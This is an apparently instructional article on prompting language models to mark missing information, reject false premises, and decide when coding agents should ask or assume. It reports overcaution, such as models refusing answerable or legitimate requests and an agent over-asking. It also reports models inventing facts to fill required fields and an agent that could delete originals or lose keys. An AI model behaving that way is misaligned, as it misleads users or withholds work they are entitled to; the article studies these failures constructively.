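*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured how often models choose the false entry. In the main test, 13 models had to describe how people were reacting to a social media post, such as one with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, without seeing the text of any reply. They answered in ordinary prose, in a form that accepted "insufficient evidence" or an empty value, and in a form that required a definite value in every field. The table gives the share of answers with fabricated reactions for six of the models.

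| Model | Prose | Form that allows "insufficient evidence" | Form that requires a value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The form alone can strongly affect whether a model invents an answer. GPT-5.5 always invented a reaction when the form left no alternative, but almost never did when it could write freely or choose "insufficient evidence". Haiku's rate was 0% because it refused to fill in the required form in all 40 trials and explained the problem in prose instead, as Opus did in 39 of 53 trials. This response is honest, but a program expecting a completed form would treat it as an error.

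The option to answer "insufficient evidence" did not help every model. All nine open models in the study fabricated in at least 60% of trials even with it. When Usman used software that prevented five of these models from writing anything outside the form, they never chose the option for the field on people's sentiment. Two sometimes chose it for a less important field, on how controversial the post was, after inventing everything else.

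Prompts and forms can also conflict. An instruction not to infer sentiment cut fabrication in prose from 39% to 4% in an earlier version of the task. The same instruction had no effect on four of the six models tested, including GPT-5.5, when they had to fill in the form that required a value. A developer who writes a careful prompt and later connects it to such a form could lose the benefit without noticing.

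The type of field also affects whether a model says that information is missing. In a second test, a support ticket recorded that nobody had transcribed the customer's call. GPT-5.5 had to choose the customer's mood from a fixed list, and it invented one in all 20 trials. The form also required a representative quote from the customer as free text, and in all 20 trials the model wrote that no quote was available. A model can report missing information in free text, but it can do so in a fixed list only if the list includes an option for it. The encryption field should therefore accept "not stated" alongside the names of methods.

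Developers can build this into the output format. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide to a feature that makes replies follow a set format, says developers must make every field compulsory but can allow an empty value in any of them. It warns that models can hallucinate to satisfy the format when the input is unrelated to it. The model fills in the fields in the order the developer lists them, so the quote should come first, the status second and the answer third.

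An empty answer is ambiguous, because the model may have looked and found nothing or may have skipped the question. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of extracting data from documents, therefore scores a field deliberately left empty differently from one missing from the output. It counts a value with no basis in the document as a hallucination, and a missing field as an omission if the document had a value for it. The status "not stated" likewise helps the employee tell a missing fact from a skipped question.

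"Inferred" is for answers that the document supports but does not contain. If the document says the supplier keeps each backup for 30 days, a deleted record should disappear from the backups after about 30 days. That answer is useful, but it depends on the supplier destroying each copy on time. With only "stated" and "not stated" available, the model would have to overstate the answer or discard it. The experiments described here did not test this third status. A model could misuse it for guesses such as "the storage is secure, so it is probably encrypted", so the instruction limits it to inferences the model can explain.

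Separate statuses do not always help either. In Yang and Wang's tests, they helped one model on its original problems but did not reliably help on new ones.

### Requests to the supplier

> After the answers, write one specific question for the supplier about each item marked "not stated" and one about each inferred answer that depends on an assumption.

A questionnaire with "not stated" in several rows is accurate but leaves the employee with work to do. The list gives them a request for each gap that they can paste into an email. It also shows whether the model has identified the gap correctly, since a vague request such as "Please send more information about security" would suggest that it hadn't.

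Models are often better at detecting that something is wrong than at identifying what it is. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) took questions that leading models could answer from supplied text and altered the question or the text so that a reliable answer was no longer possible. The model had to answer or choose one of six reasons for refusing, including missing information, ambiguity, contradictions, false premises and a mismatch in the level of detail. A refusal counted as accurate only if the model chose the right reason.

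The revised security document is closest to a mismatch in detail, such as a question about the average income in a city when the text gives two people's salaries. Given a single passage of text, the models on average answered such questions only about 6% of the time, so they nearly always detected a problem. But they called it missing information in 82% of cases and chose the right reason in less than 8%. The equivalent mistake about the supplier would be to reply that the document has no information on encryption. The employee would then ask the supplier a general question about encryption, and the supplier could truthfully reply that it encrypts its backups.

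### A final pass

> Finally, compare each answer with its quote. A quote about one kind of data does not support an answer about another. Remove anything the quote does not support, change the status if necessary and add the missing fact to the questions for the supplier. List what you removed.

Anthropic recommends a similar pass for a press release drafted from company documents. The model looks for a supporting quote for each claim, removes any claim without one and leaves empty brackets in its place. The brackets mark gaps that a silent deletion could hide from the reader. The list of removals does the same here, and also shows the employee which mistakes the model tends to make.

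The instruction has to require the model to check whether the quote supports the answer, because models tend to accept quotes that are merely on the right subject. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a study of legal citations, models accepted pages that discussed the right topic without supporting the claim, and sometimes made up an explanation of how the page supported it. The researchers then revised the prompt to tell the model to check whether the specific page supported the claim, and not to report that a page "expressly states" something unless those words or a close paraphrase appeared there. They also added an example of a related page that was the wrong one.

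The new prompt improved every model's results on the hard cases, by 6.5 to 35.5 percentage points. It helped even when the claim contained no quotation to look up, so the models were doing more than matching words. The final instruction's sentence about different kinds of data follows the same idea by naming a specific way a related quote can fail.

A final pass will still miss some errors, because slight exaggeration is hard to judge. Mohammadi used Claude Haiku 4.5 to grade the answers in the earlier experiment. With the restriction in place, Haiku found added or exaggerated claims in 2% of its own answers to covered parts and 8% of Llama's. When the more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded the same answers, the figures were 17% and 19%. Mohammadi also graded 30 parts by hand without seeing the models' grades, and agreed with Haiku on 20 and with Sonnet on 22. Most disagreements were about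 whether a covered part contained an added claim, and on rereading, Mohammadi found errors in both the hand grades and the models' grades.

These results suggest having a more capable model do the final check in a separate conversation, particularly if a small model wrote the answers. If a decision depends on encryption, the employee should also read the quote in that row. This is faster than reading the document, and the quote is already next to the answer because of the quote-first instruction.

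### A finished reply

The made-up reply below is based on the revised document, in which the supplier encrypts its backups. It responds to the questionnaire's questions about which encryption protects data at rest, how long a deleted record can remain in backups, and how staff sign in.

> The document does not name the encryption used for data at rest. The supplier encrypts its backup copies, but the document does not specify the method or whether the supplier encrypts live data.

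| Question | Quote | Status | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data at rest: does the supplier encrypt backups? | "keep each encrypted copy for 30 days at a second site" | Stated | Yes |
| Data at rest: which method does it use for backups? | No relevant quote | Not stated | |
| Data at rest: does it encrypt live data, and how? | "We keep all customer data in secure storage in our own data centres." | Not stated | |
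| How long can a deleted record remain in backups? | "keep each encrypted copy for 30 days at a second site" | Inferred | About 30 days, if the supplier destroys each copy on time |
| How do staff sign in? | "Staff sign in with two-factor authentication." | Stated | With two-factor authentication |

> *Questions for the supplier*
>
> 1. Do you encrypt live customer data on disk? If so, which algorithm and key length do you use?
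> 2. Which algorithm and key length do you use for backup copies?
> 3. Do you destroy each backup copy after 30 days?
>
> *Removed in the final check*
>
> "The supplier encrypts all data at rest." The supporting quote covers only backup copies.

The question about data at rest takes up three rows because the document answers only part of it. With a single row, the model would have had to write either "encrypted", which is too broad, or "not stated", which leaves out the fact about backups. The row on live data is marked "not stated" but still includes the sentence about secure storage, so the employee can see that the model found the sentence and did not treat it as an answer.

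### When the passage never reached the model

The supplier's document is short enough to give to the model whole. For a long manual or a folder of policies, developers often use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which search software selects passages that seem relevant and the model receives only those. If the encryption method is on page 61, under "Cryptographic controls", a search for "data at rest" might miss it. The model would then mark the method "not stated", which would be correct for the passages it received but wrong for the manual.

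If a model is told to answer only from the supplied text, this failure is certain whenever the search misses the relevant passage. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a model was given three true but irrelevant passages and told to answer only from them. It abstained in all 147 trials, although it knew many of the answers. With no passages and a different instruction, it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly, about six percentage points more than with the passages the search normally supplied. For example, the model knew which team Colin Kaepernick had played for, but replied "Not enough information" when the search had missed the relevant passage.

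Relaxing the restriction would help with questions about football teams, but not with questions about one supplier's encryption. In a system that uses retrieval, "not in the passages supplied" is a more accurate status than "not stated", because it lets the employee know that the answer may be elsewhere in the manual. Before anybody writes to the supplier, the software should search again with other terms, such as "AES", "cryptographic" and "key management".

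Giving the model the entire manual avoids the search, but the model can then overlook the passage. In Ebrahimzadeh and Salili's experiment, the cautious instruction did the most harm when the text was as long as the model could accept. GPT-5-mini found 89% of the stated facts at that length without the instruction and 72% with it. A "not stated" answer about a very long document is therefore worth checking, for example with an ordinary text search for "encrypt".

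More passages also give models more chances to answer wrongly. In *RefusalBench*, the best refusal accuracy was 73.0% with one passage (Claude Sonnet 4) and 47.4% with several (DeepSeek R1). When necessary information was missing, models on average answered anyway in 11.5% of cases with one passage and 56.9% with several. The single-passage and multi-passage questions came from different sources, so the number of passages may not explain the whole difference. Irrelevant passages did sometimes mislead the models, as when one about a charging foul in sport distracted them from one about credit charges.

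Given one passage, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 extra tokens to reason raised its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and Muhamed and colleagues found that training affected refusal accuracy, so newer models may do better.

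Finally, the text that reaches the model may be wrong. Setiawan changed a name, date or number in one passage so that it supported a false answer. Without a rule about abstaining, the three small models answered 58.2% of the affected questions. The rule reduced this to 41.6%, and having the models first reason about whether the passages were sufficient reduced it to 37.8%. The passages seemed sufficient, so a check for missing information had little to detect.

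Comparing each answer with what the model remembered from training reduced the figure to 13.3%. But it also reduced the share of questions the models answered when the passages were sound, from 79.3% to a third. The models would also have no such memory of a little-known supplier. If the supplier's document named AES-256 but was out of date, the answer would pass every step of the prompt with a perfect supporting quote. The employee would need a second source, such as an independent audit report, to discover the error.

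## Prompting a model to challenge a false premise

The security questionnaire contained an open question about which encryption the supplier uses. The employee might instead ask, "Why does the supplier use AES-128?" AES-128 is the same cipher as AES-256 with a shorter key. Nothing in the document suggests that the supplier uses AES-128, and the employee may be remembering another company's document.

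This question is harder for a model to handle than the open one. A model can answer "Which encryption protects data at rest?" by saying that the document names none. But a direct answer to "why" gives a reason for using AES-128, which implies that the supplier does use it. Reasons are also easy to find, since AES-128 is fast and cryptographers regard it as secure. An employee given these accurate facts about the cipher would still come away believing that the supplier uses it, which the document doesn't say.

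To avoid this, the model has to detect the assumption and withhold the explanation the question calls for. Training makes this harder. People mostly ask why something happened when it did happen, so explanations usually follow such questions in the training text. Raters' preference for agreeable answers may strengthen the habit. Correcting the assumption also becomes harder once a reply begins "The supplier uses AES-128 because", since the correction would have to contradict those words.

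### Why Harry Kane won, and whether he did

The form of a question can determine whether a model answers correctly. In an informal test from January 2025, described in *Can you prompt LLMs to admit when they don't know the answer?*, Shaw (2025) asked a GPT-4 assistant with web search why Harry Kane had won the Ballon d'Or, the annual award for the world's best footballer, so many times. Kane had never won it, but the assistant replied that he had won several times because of exceptional goal-scoring and consistent performances. When Shaw asked in the same session whether Kane had ever won the award, the assistant correctly replied that he had not.

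The wording was probably not the only cause. The assistant had cited a BBC article about the Gerd Müller Trophy, a goal-scoring prize that Kane had shared and that is presented at the same ceremony. When a colleague of Shaw's asked the same question from another part of the world, the assistant found a different source and answered correctly. GPT-4o without web search also rejected the premise and replied that Kane had not won even once, "let alone multiple times". So the assistant was asked for an explanation and found material for one in an article about a similar prize. The same could happen to the employee if the supplier's document mentioned AES-128 for data crossing a network. A model looking for a reason could take that passage as confirmation that the supplier also uses AES-128 on its disks.

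Shaw then tried a common remedy, telling the model what to do when it doesn't know the answer. The system prompt told GPT-4o to reply with a shrugging emoji. GPT-4o correctly replied with the emoji to the words "Cat. Potato. Salad." and still wrote a working program to solve a card game. But it also replied with the emoji to a request for a ten-line Python program to calculate tides in three places.

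Without the extra line, GPT-4o had attempted the tide program. Its code produced the same simple wave for every location, and Shaw considered it useless. But GPT-4o also explained that the formula was a stand-in and that real predictions would need tide data, which is what the user needed to know. The shrug left out this explanation as well as the bad code.

Shaw doesn't report trying the line on the question about Kane, and there is reason to doubt it would have helped. The assistant could tell that Kane had not won when asked directly. An instruction about not knowing the answer does not clearly apply to a model that has the right information and needs to contradict the user.

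### Four instructions for a loaded question

One approach is to make the model write out the assumptions before it writes anything else:

> Before you answer, list what the question assumes. Next to each assumption, copy the sentence in the document that supports it, or write "no support". If an assumption has no support, begin your reply by saying so, and answer only the parts of the question that do not depend on it.

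The question "Why does the supplier use AES-128?" presupposes that the supplier encrypts its customers' data, that it uses AES-128 to do so, and that the document gives the reason. A model that follows the instruction has to write "no support" next to each assumption before it can begin an explanation.

The evidence for asking a model to list its assumptions is indirect. Gu and colleagues found that telling a model to check first for missing information helped, but they did not ask it for a list of assumptions. A list can also omit the one assumption that is wrong, or be full of trivial ones, such as that the supplier exists. On ordinary questions it makes the reply longer for no benefit, so a developer may want to hide the list from users.

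Another option is to turn "why" into "whether":

> Does the document name AES-128 as the cipher the supplier uses for stored data? Answer yes or no, and quote the sentence that names it.

This is a version of the bare question used to check whether a model notices a gap, and the employee would have to notice the assumption before asking it. A developer can't rely on users to do that, so the software could send each question to the model with a different instruction first:

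> Rewrite this question as a yes-or-no question about the fact it takes for granted. Do not answer it.

The software would then have the model answer the rewritten question from the document, and pass on the original question only if the answer was yes. Shaw's second question about Kane worked this way, and yes-or-no questions also led Opus 5 to reject impossible engineering designs that it had accepted in full answers. However, a rewritten question can still contain the unsupported premise. For example, "Is AES-128 a good choice for the supplier?" assumes that the supplier uses AES-128.

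The model may also need explicit permission to reject the question:

> If the question assumes something that is false or that the document does not support, do not answer it as asked. Name the faulty assumption and explain what the document does contain. If the document supports the assumption, answer normally.

The last sentence is meant to prevent false alarms. The instruction to name the assumption guards against a bare refusal, which would leave the employee still believing the false premise about AES-128 and wondering why the model didn't answer.

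The remaining technique is to put the relevant fact ahead of the answer. The user can supply the fact, or the prompt can ask the model for it:

> First write down everything in the document about how the supplier protects stored data. Then answer the question using only what you have written.

This helps for the same reason as quoting before analysis. Its advantage over the list of assumptions is that the model only has to collect what the document contains on the subject, without working out what is wrong with the question.

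With these instructions, a good reply to the employee would be something like this:

> The document doesn't mention AES-128 or any other encryption for stored data, only "secure storage". If you learned about AES-128 from another source, you could check that it refers to this supplier and its stored data. You could also ask the supplier: "Do you encrypt stored customer data? If so, which cipher and key length do you use, and why did you choose them?"

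The reply does not claim that the supplier uses something other than AES-128. A model can call the premise about Kane false because Kane's record is public, but the document leaves open whether the supplier uses AES-128. A model that replied "The supplier does not use AES-128" would replace one unsupported statement with another.

### Letters about identical drugs

*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a study in *npj Digital Medicine*, directly tested both permission to reject and putting the fact first. Many medicines have two names. Acetaminophen, for example, is the generic name of the drug in Tylenol. The researchers told five models that a medicine had new side effects and asked for a persuasive letter advising people to take another one instead. The second medicine was the same drug under its other name, so any such letter would mislead its readers.

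The researchers used 50 drugs, from very common to fairly rare. Some of them had already found that these models could match each drug's two names almost perfectly, so a failure would not be due to ignorance. Even so, three of the models wrote a misleading letter every time they were given the plain request.

| Model | Requests rejected, plain prompt | Requests rejected, with permission and the fact |
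|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| Llama 3 70B | 21 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 of 50 | At least 33 of 50 |

Permission alone raised rejections from zero to 31 for GPT-4o and to 32 for GPT-4, but it made little difference to the two Llama models. Adding the fact about the names raised GPT-4o and GPT-4 to 47 rejections each, and each time they also explained that the two names referred to the same drug. Permission therefore accounted for about two thirds of the improvement in those two models.

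The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, reacted differently. With both hints, it rejected 33 requests without giving the correct reason, up from one with the plain prompt. Such a refusal prevents a misleading letter, but a user who asks why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol will still think they are different drugs.

Chen and colleagues describe the hint about the fact in two ways, as an instruction to recall how the names correspond and as a statement that the names refer to the same drug. The instruction is more practical for anyone copying the technique because it can stay general, like the one above about stored data. A user who can state the fact already knows that the request makes no sense, and the researchers point out that nobody can prepare the right fact for every faulty request.

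The comparison of prompts included only illogical requests, so it can't show how often the hints would make a model reject a sensible one. In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 examples of good rejections. On 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the examples, rejections rose from 12 to 100 for GPT-4o mini and from 30 to 99 for Llama. To check for false alarms, the researchers then gave the two fine-tuned models 20 reasonable requests, half of them based on real drug recalls. GPT-4o mini carried out 15 and Llama 12.

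Chen and colleagues conclude that the training did not cause excessive rejection, partly because the models always explained that the request might be unrealistic. That reading is generous, because even though the sample is small, rejecting a quarter or more of legitimate requests would be a serious fault in a working system, and people need help passing on news such as a real drug recall. Developers who let a model reject questions should therefore also test it on legitimate ones.

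### Invented details in patient cases

A false premise can also be in the background material for a question. The employee might paste in a colleague's notes, which mention a certificate the supplier supposedly holds, and then ask about something else. Even if no such certificate exists, the model may describe what it covers.

Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested this in a study published in *Communications Medicine* in August 2025, using fictional patient cases that each contained one made-up disease, symptom or test. They gave the cases to several models, first without guidance and then with a one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate. Without the caution, the models routinely elaborated on the invented detail and confidently explained conditions that do not exist, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study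 Finds*.

The figures come from a summary of the paper by Respan, a software vendor, and cover 300 cases and six models. The models repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in 65.9% of replies by default and in 44.2% with the caution. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of a model's word choice, did not help. The trade magazine Medical Economics (2025) reported rates of up to 83% without safeguards.

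Overall, the caution cut errors by about a third, though one of the senior researchers described it as cutting them "nearly in half". More than two in five replies still treated the invented detail as real. The caution was worth adding because it was only one line, but it helped much less than permission and the relevant fact helped GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the drug study.

The two studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but there are plausible reasons for the gap. A warning that something may be inaccurate gives the model nothing to compare the case with and no instruction for handling a suspicious detail. Recognizing an invented disease is also harder than rejecting the letter, which a model can do if it has learned that acetaminophen and Tylenol are the same drug. The model has no such fact to use against an invented disease, and has to distinguish it from a real disease so rare that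 it hardly appeared in the training text.

For the employee's pasted notes, a more specific caution could cover both weaknesses:

> The notes below may contain errors. If they mention a standard, certificate or method that you do not recognise, or that is not in the supplier's document, point this out and do not explain what it might be.

This wording treats an unfamiliar name as something to check, which suits both invented certificates and real but obscure ones. The Mount Sinai study did not test this kind of caution.

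The same group later repeated its tests on GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), first released as a preprint. According to Respan, GPT-5 accepted the invented detail in 65% of cases when the prompt did not include the caution, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. The newer and generally more capable model was therefore no safer in this respect. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so this result is a reason to test current models but doesn't estimate how they behave.

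### A hundred nonsense questions

Some premises are meaningless, so no fact could make them true. *BullshitBench v2*, a benchmark by Peter Gostev, consists of 100 questions with such premises, which combine real technical terms in ways that sound plausible but make no sense. Ashita Orbis' *Benchmarking "Bullshit Detection"* gives the example of a question about "pyloric resonance frequency calibration" in databases, where "pyloric" is a word for the outlet of the stomach. Forty of the questions are about software, and finance, law, medicine and physics have 15 each. Gostev constructed the questions using 13 techniques, including inventing plausible frameworks and putting real mechanisms in places where they can't apply.

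Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each grade every reply, and the final grade is their average. A reply is green if it clearly rejects the question as incoherent, amber if it flags some problems but still engages with the premise, and red if it treats the question as valid. The employee's question about AES-128 is coherent, but replies to it could vary in the same way. A red reply would explain why the supplier chose AES-128, an amber one would mention that the document names no cipher but explain the choice anyway, and a green one would make clear that the document does not support the question's premise.

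Arena, a site that ranks AI models, reports results for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The share of green replies ranged from 2% to 91%.

| Model | Developer | Clear rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | Alibaba | 78% |
| Grok 4.20 (multi-agent) | xAI | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 37% |
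| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 13% |
| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | 2% |

Claude models took the top 11 places, but their lead was recent. Claude Opus 4.1 had scored 43%, and according to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every developer accepted nonsense at least half the time before the third quarter of 2025. Larger models tended to do better, but size explains only part of the differences. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 13% with 685 billion parameters, while Qwen 3.5 scored 78% with 397 billion. Arena infers that developers can train a model to reject nonsense, and that the ability doesn't simply come with scale.

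Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since replaced the models in the table, so it is more useful as evidence of how widely developers can differ than as a guide to choosing a model now. A high score also may not carry over to other false premises. Claude Opus 4.8, a later model from Anthropic, which had the best results, rejected none of Yang and Wang's 20 questions about impossible beams. Rejecting an incoherent question seems to be a separate skill from rejecting a coherent one that contains an impossible number.

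Arena found that more reasoning did not reliably increase the share of green replies, and reduced it in several families of models. In a separate analysis of 25 pairs, each comparing one model at two levels of reasoning, scores improved with more reasoning in eight, fell in 11 and did not change significantly in six. Arena tentatively suggests that training for reasoning rewards models for solving whatever problem they receive, so they use the extra reasoning to build an answer. Kirichenko and colleagues' results fit that explanation, because the reasoning models in their study invented missing details and then calculated with them. A higher reasoning setting therefore does not replace an instruction in the prompt to check the question.

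### Noticing nonsense and rejecting it

The analysis of reasoning comes from Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique based on 8,000 of the benchmark's published replies. Its main objection is that the grades combine whether a model noticed the nonsense with whether it refused to go along with it. The judges are told to give the lowest grade to a reply that recognises the odd terms as a metaphor and then answers on that basis. For instance, all three gave zero to a Gemini 2.0 Flash reply that pointed out that "fiduciary intensity" was not a standard legal term but then defined it and built a scoring system around it.

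To see how common this was, Ashita Orbis searched the replies for phrases such as "nonsensical" and "not a real concept". These appeared in 194 of the 3,242 red replies, or about 6%. The true share could be higher, because they appeared in only a third of the green replies, all of which rejected the nonsense in some form. A looser search that included words like "metaphor" raised the share to 25%, but those words were about twice as common in red replies as in green ones, so they are not a sign that a model noticed anything wrong.

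Even so, the objection does little to explain the gap between developers. On the benchmark's scale from 0 to 2, Anthropic's models averaged 1.352 and OpenAI's 0.769. Moving all 194 of those replies up to the middle grade would raise the averages to 1.364 and 0.782. DeepSeek's average would rise more, from 0.428 to 0.483, but would still be far behind.

Ashita Orbis also argues that the grading puts long replies at a disadvantage, because the judges consider whether the answer outweighs the objection. Claude's replies averaged about 1,500 characters, and those of most other models were more than twice as long. When reasoning made a model's replies longer, its score tended to fall. But a long reply may score badly because it answers nonsense at length, as seems to have happened in Orbis's main example. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro opened its reply to a legal question by rejecting the premise.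 With reasoning, it called the question magnificent and assembled an answer from psychological theories. Orbis treats the second reply as a sign of deeper understanding, but it would have told a user nothing about the fault in the question.

The judges are a further source of uncertainty. They disagreed on the grades for 30% of the replies, and their overall agreement fell just short of the usual minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. Gemini used the middle grade only 5.2% of the time. GPT-5.2 graded OpenAI's models noticeably more leniently than the other two judges did. But the Claude judge graded Anthropic's models slightly more strictly than the others did, so favouritism does not explain Anthropic's lead.

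A more serious weakness for practical use is that every question in the set is nonsense, so the results don't show how often the leading models object to unusual questions that make sense. A developer choosing a model for lawyers or doctors, who use many rare terms, would also need to know that.

The critique itself contains the best defence of the benchmark, which is that someone who asks about an invented medical concept and receives a treatment plan may be in danger whether or not the model recognised the invention. The benchmark's description is consistent with this, since it covers calling out nonsense clearly and not continuing with confidence, as well as detecting it. But the charts are misleading because they label the share of green replies a "detection rate".

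Ashita Orbis suggests scoring detection and communication separately, which would also suit the question about AES-128. Suppose a model points out that the document names no cipher and also gives the usual reasons companies choose AES-128. If the correction comes first and the reasons are clearly about companies in general, the employee gets an accurate answer and some useful background. If the correction comes in the last line, after three paragraphs about "the supplier's choice", the model has detected the problem just as well, but an employee who stops reading early will miss the correction.

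## Deciding when the model should ask, assume or stop

Suppose the company decides to keep its customer records itself, and a manager gives this instruction to a coding agent, a model that can edit files and run commands:

> Store these customer records encrypted.

This example is constructed too. The request doesn't say which cipher to use, where to keep the key (the secret value that unlocks the records), or how to get the records back if somebody loses the key. The agent has to choose a cipher and put the key somewhere to do the job, but it can finish without considering recovery.

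"AES-256" was a fabrication in the security questionnaire, but here it is a sensible choice. The questionnaire required a fact about the supplier, which the model could not change by writing something down. The manager wants the agent to do some work, and if the agent picks AES-256 and uses it, that becomes the true answer. A model can therefore fill some gaps in a request by making a decision, provided it tells the user.

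### Defaults the agent can undo

AES-256 is a safe default for the cipher because well-tested code for it is available. If the company turns out to need a different cipher, the agent can decrypt the records with the key and re-encrypt them.

The location of the key is harder to change, because every program that reads the records has to find the key in its new place. The agent could write the key into the program's code, save it on the same disk as the records, or use a key management service, a separate system that stores keys and controls who can use them. If the key was in the code, anyone who copied it from there still has it after the move.

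An agent that encrypts a company's records has no safe default for backing up the key. Losing the only key to well-encrypted records has the same effect as deleting them. The agent might save the key on one server, encrypt the records and then delete the readable originals to tidy up. Everything would work until that server's disk failed. A spare copy of the key would prevent the loss, but somebody at the company has to decide who holds it, because that person could read every record.

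The agent can make most of the job reversible by deleting the originals last. It can encrypt a copy, check that the spare key opens it, and wait for the manager to confirm before deleting anything. Until then, no mistake with the cipher or the key loses any data. But the originals also remain readable, so the manager shouldn't take weeks to confirm.

### The cost of a question

An agent that asks about everything is tiresome, and one that never asks will sooner or later make an expensive mistake. A simple rule is to ask when

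> chance that the default is wrong × cost of correcting it > cost of interrupting

Suppose the manager takes 2 minutes to read and answer a question, and the default has a 10% chance of being wrong. If correcting it would take an hour, going ahead without asking loses 6 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. If correcting it would take only 5 minutes, the average loss is half a minute, so the agent should assume the default and say so.

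| Missing detail | Chance the default is wrong | Cost of correcting it | Average cost of assuming | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher | 10% | 5 minutes | Half a minute | Assume AES-256 and say so |
| Where to keep the key | 10% | 1 hour | 6 minutes | Ask |
| Who can recover the key | No safe default | The records | Too high to accept | Ask, and stop before deleting the originals |

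If an agent's default has a 10% chance of being wrong and asking takes 2 minutes, asking and assuming take the same time on average when a wrong default would cause 20 minutes of rework. If it would cause an hour of rework, the agent should ask unless it is about 97% sure of its default. These percentages and times are invented, and a developer would have to estimate their own.

The time needed to correct a choice depends on how soon somebody notices it. If the agent reports that it used AES-256, the manager can object the same day and lose 5 minutes. If the agent doesn't report it, other programs may depend on the cipher by the time anyone finds out, and the correction could take an hour. The average time lost would then be 6 minutes, and the agent should have asked.

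Some interruptions also delay work more than others. An agent working overnight could lose eight hours by stopping to ask where to keep the key, so it would do better to make a reversible choice, carry on and put the question in its morning report. But it can leave deleting the originals until morning and lose almost nothing.

The rule assumes that the user can answer. A manager who knows little about cryptography would have to guess if the agent asked which AES mode to use, but could easily decide who should be able to recover the records. The agent should therefore ask what the company needs and choose the technical means itself.

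### Wording for the coding task

Nobody knows the probabilities precisely, so it is better for the developer to sort the likely decisions in advance than to have the agent do the arithmetic in the middle of a task. This instruction covers the cheap ones:

> If I left out a detail, look for it in the project's files first. If it is not there and a wrong choice would take less than 20 minutes to change, choose a common, safe option, tell me what you chose, and continue.

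For more expensive decisions, the prompt should name the ones the developer can foresee:

> Ask me before you decide where to keep encryption keys, who can recover them, or anything else that would take longer than 20 minutes to change. Put your questions in one message and recommend an answer to each. While you wait, continue with work that does not depend on my answers.

The recommendations make the interruption shorter because the manager can often just agree. A third instruction protects the data:

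> Do not delete or overwrite the only readable copy of a record, or the only copy of a key, until I confirm that step. If I have not replied, stop there and report what is finished and what you need from me.

The agent also needs a place to record its assumptions:

> End with a list headed "Assumptions". For each one, give the detail I left out, what you chose, why you chose it and how to change it. Save the same list in the project.

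The saved copy is for the next programmer, who won't see the conversation. With these instructions, the agent might report:

> I encrypted a copy of the records with a temporary key and read it back successfully. I have not deleted the originals.
>
> *Assumptions*
>
> You did not name a cipher, so I used AES-256, which the project's software already supports. You can change it by editing the cipher setting and running the encryption script again.
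>
> *Questions*
>
> 1. Where should I keep the permanent key? I recommend the key management service that your billing program uses.
> 2. Who should be able to recover the key? I recommend two people, in case one of them leaves.
> 3. Once I have tested recovery, may I delete the readable originals?

### OpenAI's advice from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2

Model developers publish sample prompts for this problem, and OpenAI's have changed a great deal. In 2025, OpenAI offered a block of instructions for GPT-5 labelled "persistence", which included the line "Never stop or hand back to the user when you encounter uncertainty". The agent was to choose the most reasonable assumption, act on it and document it afterwards, on the grounds that it could always adjust later.

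That is true of the cipher but not of a lost key. Elsewhere in the same guide, OpenAI advised developers to set different thresholds for different tools. An agent should check with the user before making a payment or deleting a file even if it is only slightly uncertain, but before running a search only if it is very uncertain. A developer who copied only the persistence block would have missed this advice.

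The guide also describes a setting where it made sense for the model to almost never ask. The code editor Cursor let users reject the model's edits, so a wrong edit was easy to undo. Cursor told GPT-5 that users would see its edits as proposed changes they could reject, so it should make them instead of asking whether to go ahead.

The *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* (Singh and Okcular, December 2025) gives OpenAI's customers a prompt for ambiguous or incomplete requests. The prompt has the model point out the problem, then either ask up to three precise questions or present two or three interpretations with labelled assumptions. But the guide's prompt for web research forbids clarifying questions and has the model cover every plausible meaning, and its prompt for designing interfaces has the model choose the simplest valid interpretation.

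Weighing the time a model might waste against the time a question takes can justify each of these policies, even though they look inconsistent. A reader can skip a paragraph about a meaning they didn't intend, and a designer can usually change a button quickly. Building three versions of the encrypted store would waste far more time than asking a question.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification, and it may stop when the user expects it to make an assumption and continue. OpenAI had been guarding against the opposite tendency. To counter the new one, the guide includes prompts that encourage action. One tells the model to treat phrases such as "can you" and "help me" as instructions to do the work.

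Another prompt tells the model to finish everything it is already authorised to do before asking a question, so that the user can approve a concrete result. This works well for the question about deleting the originals, since the manager can judge a tested backup more easily than a plan for one. It works less well for the question about the key's location, because the agent might build the whole system around the wrong service before asking.

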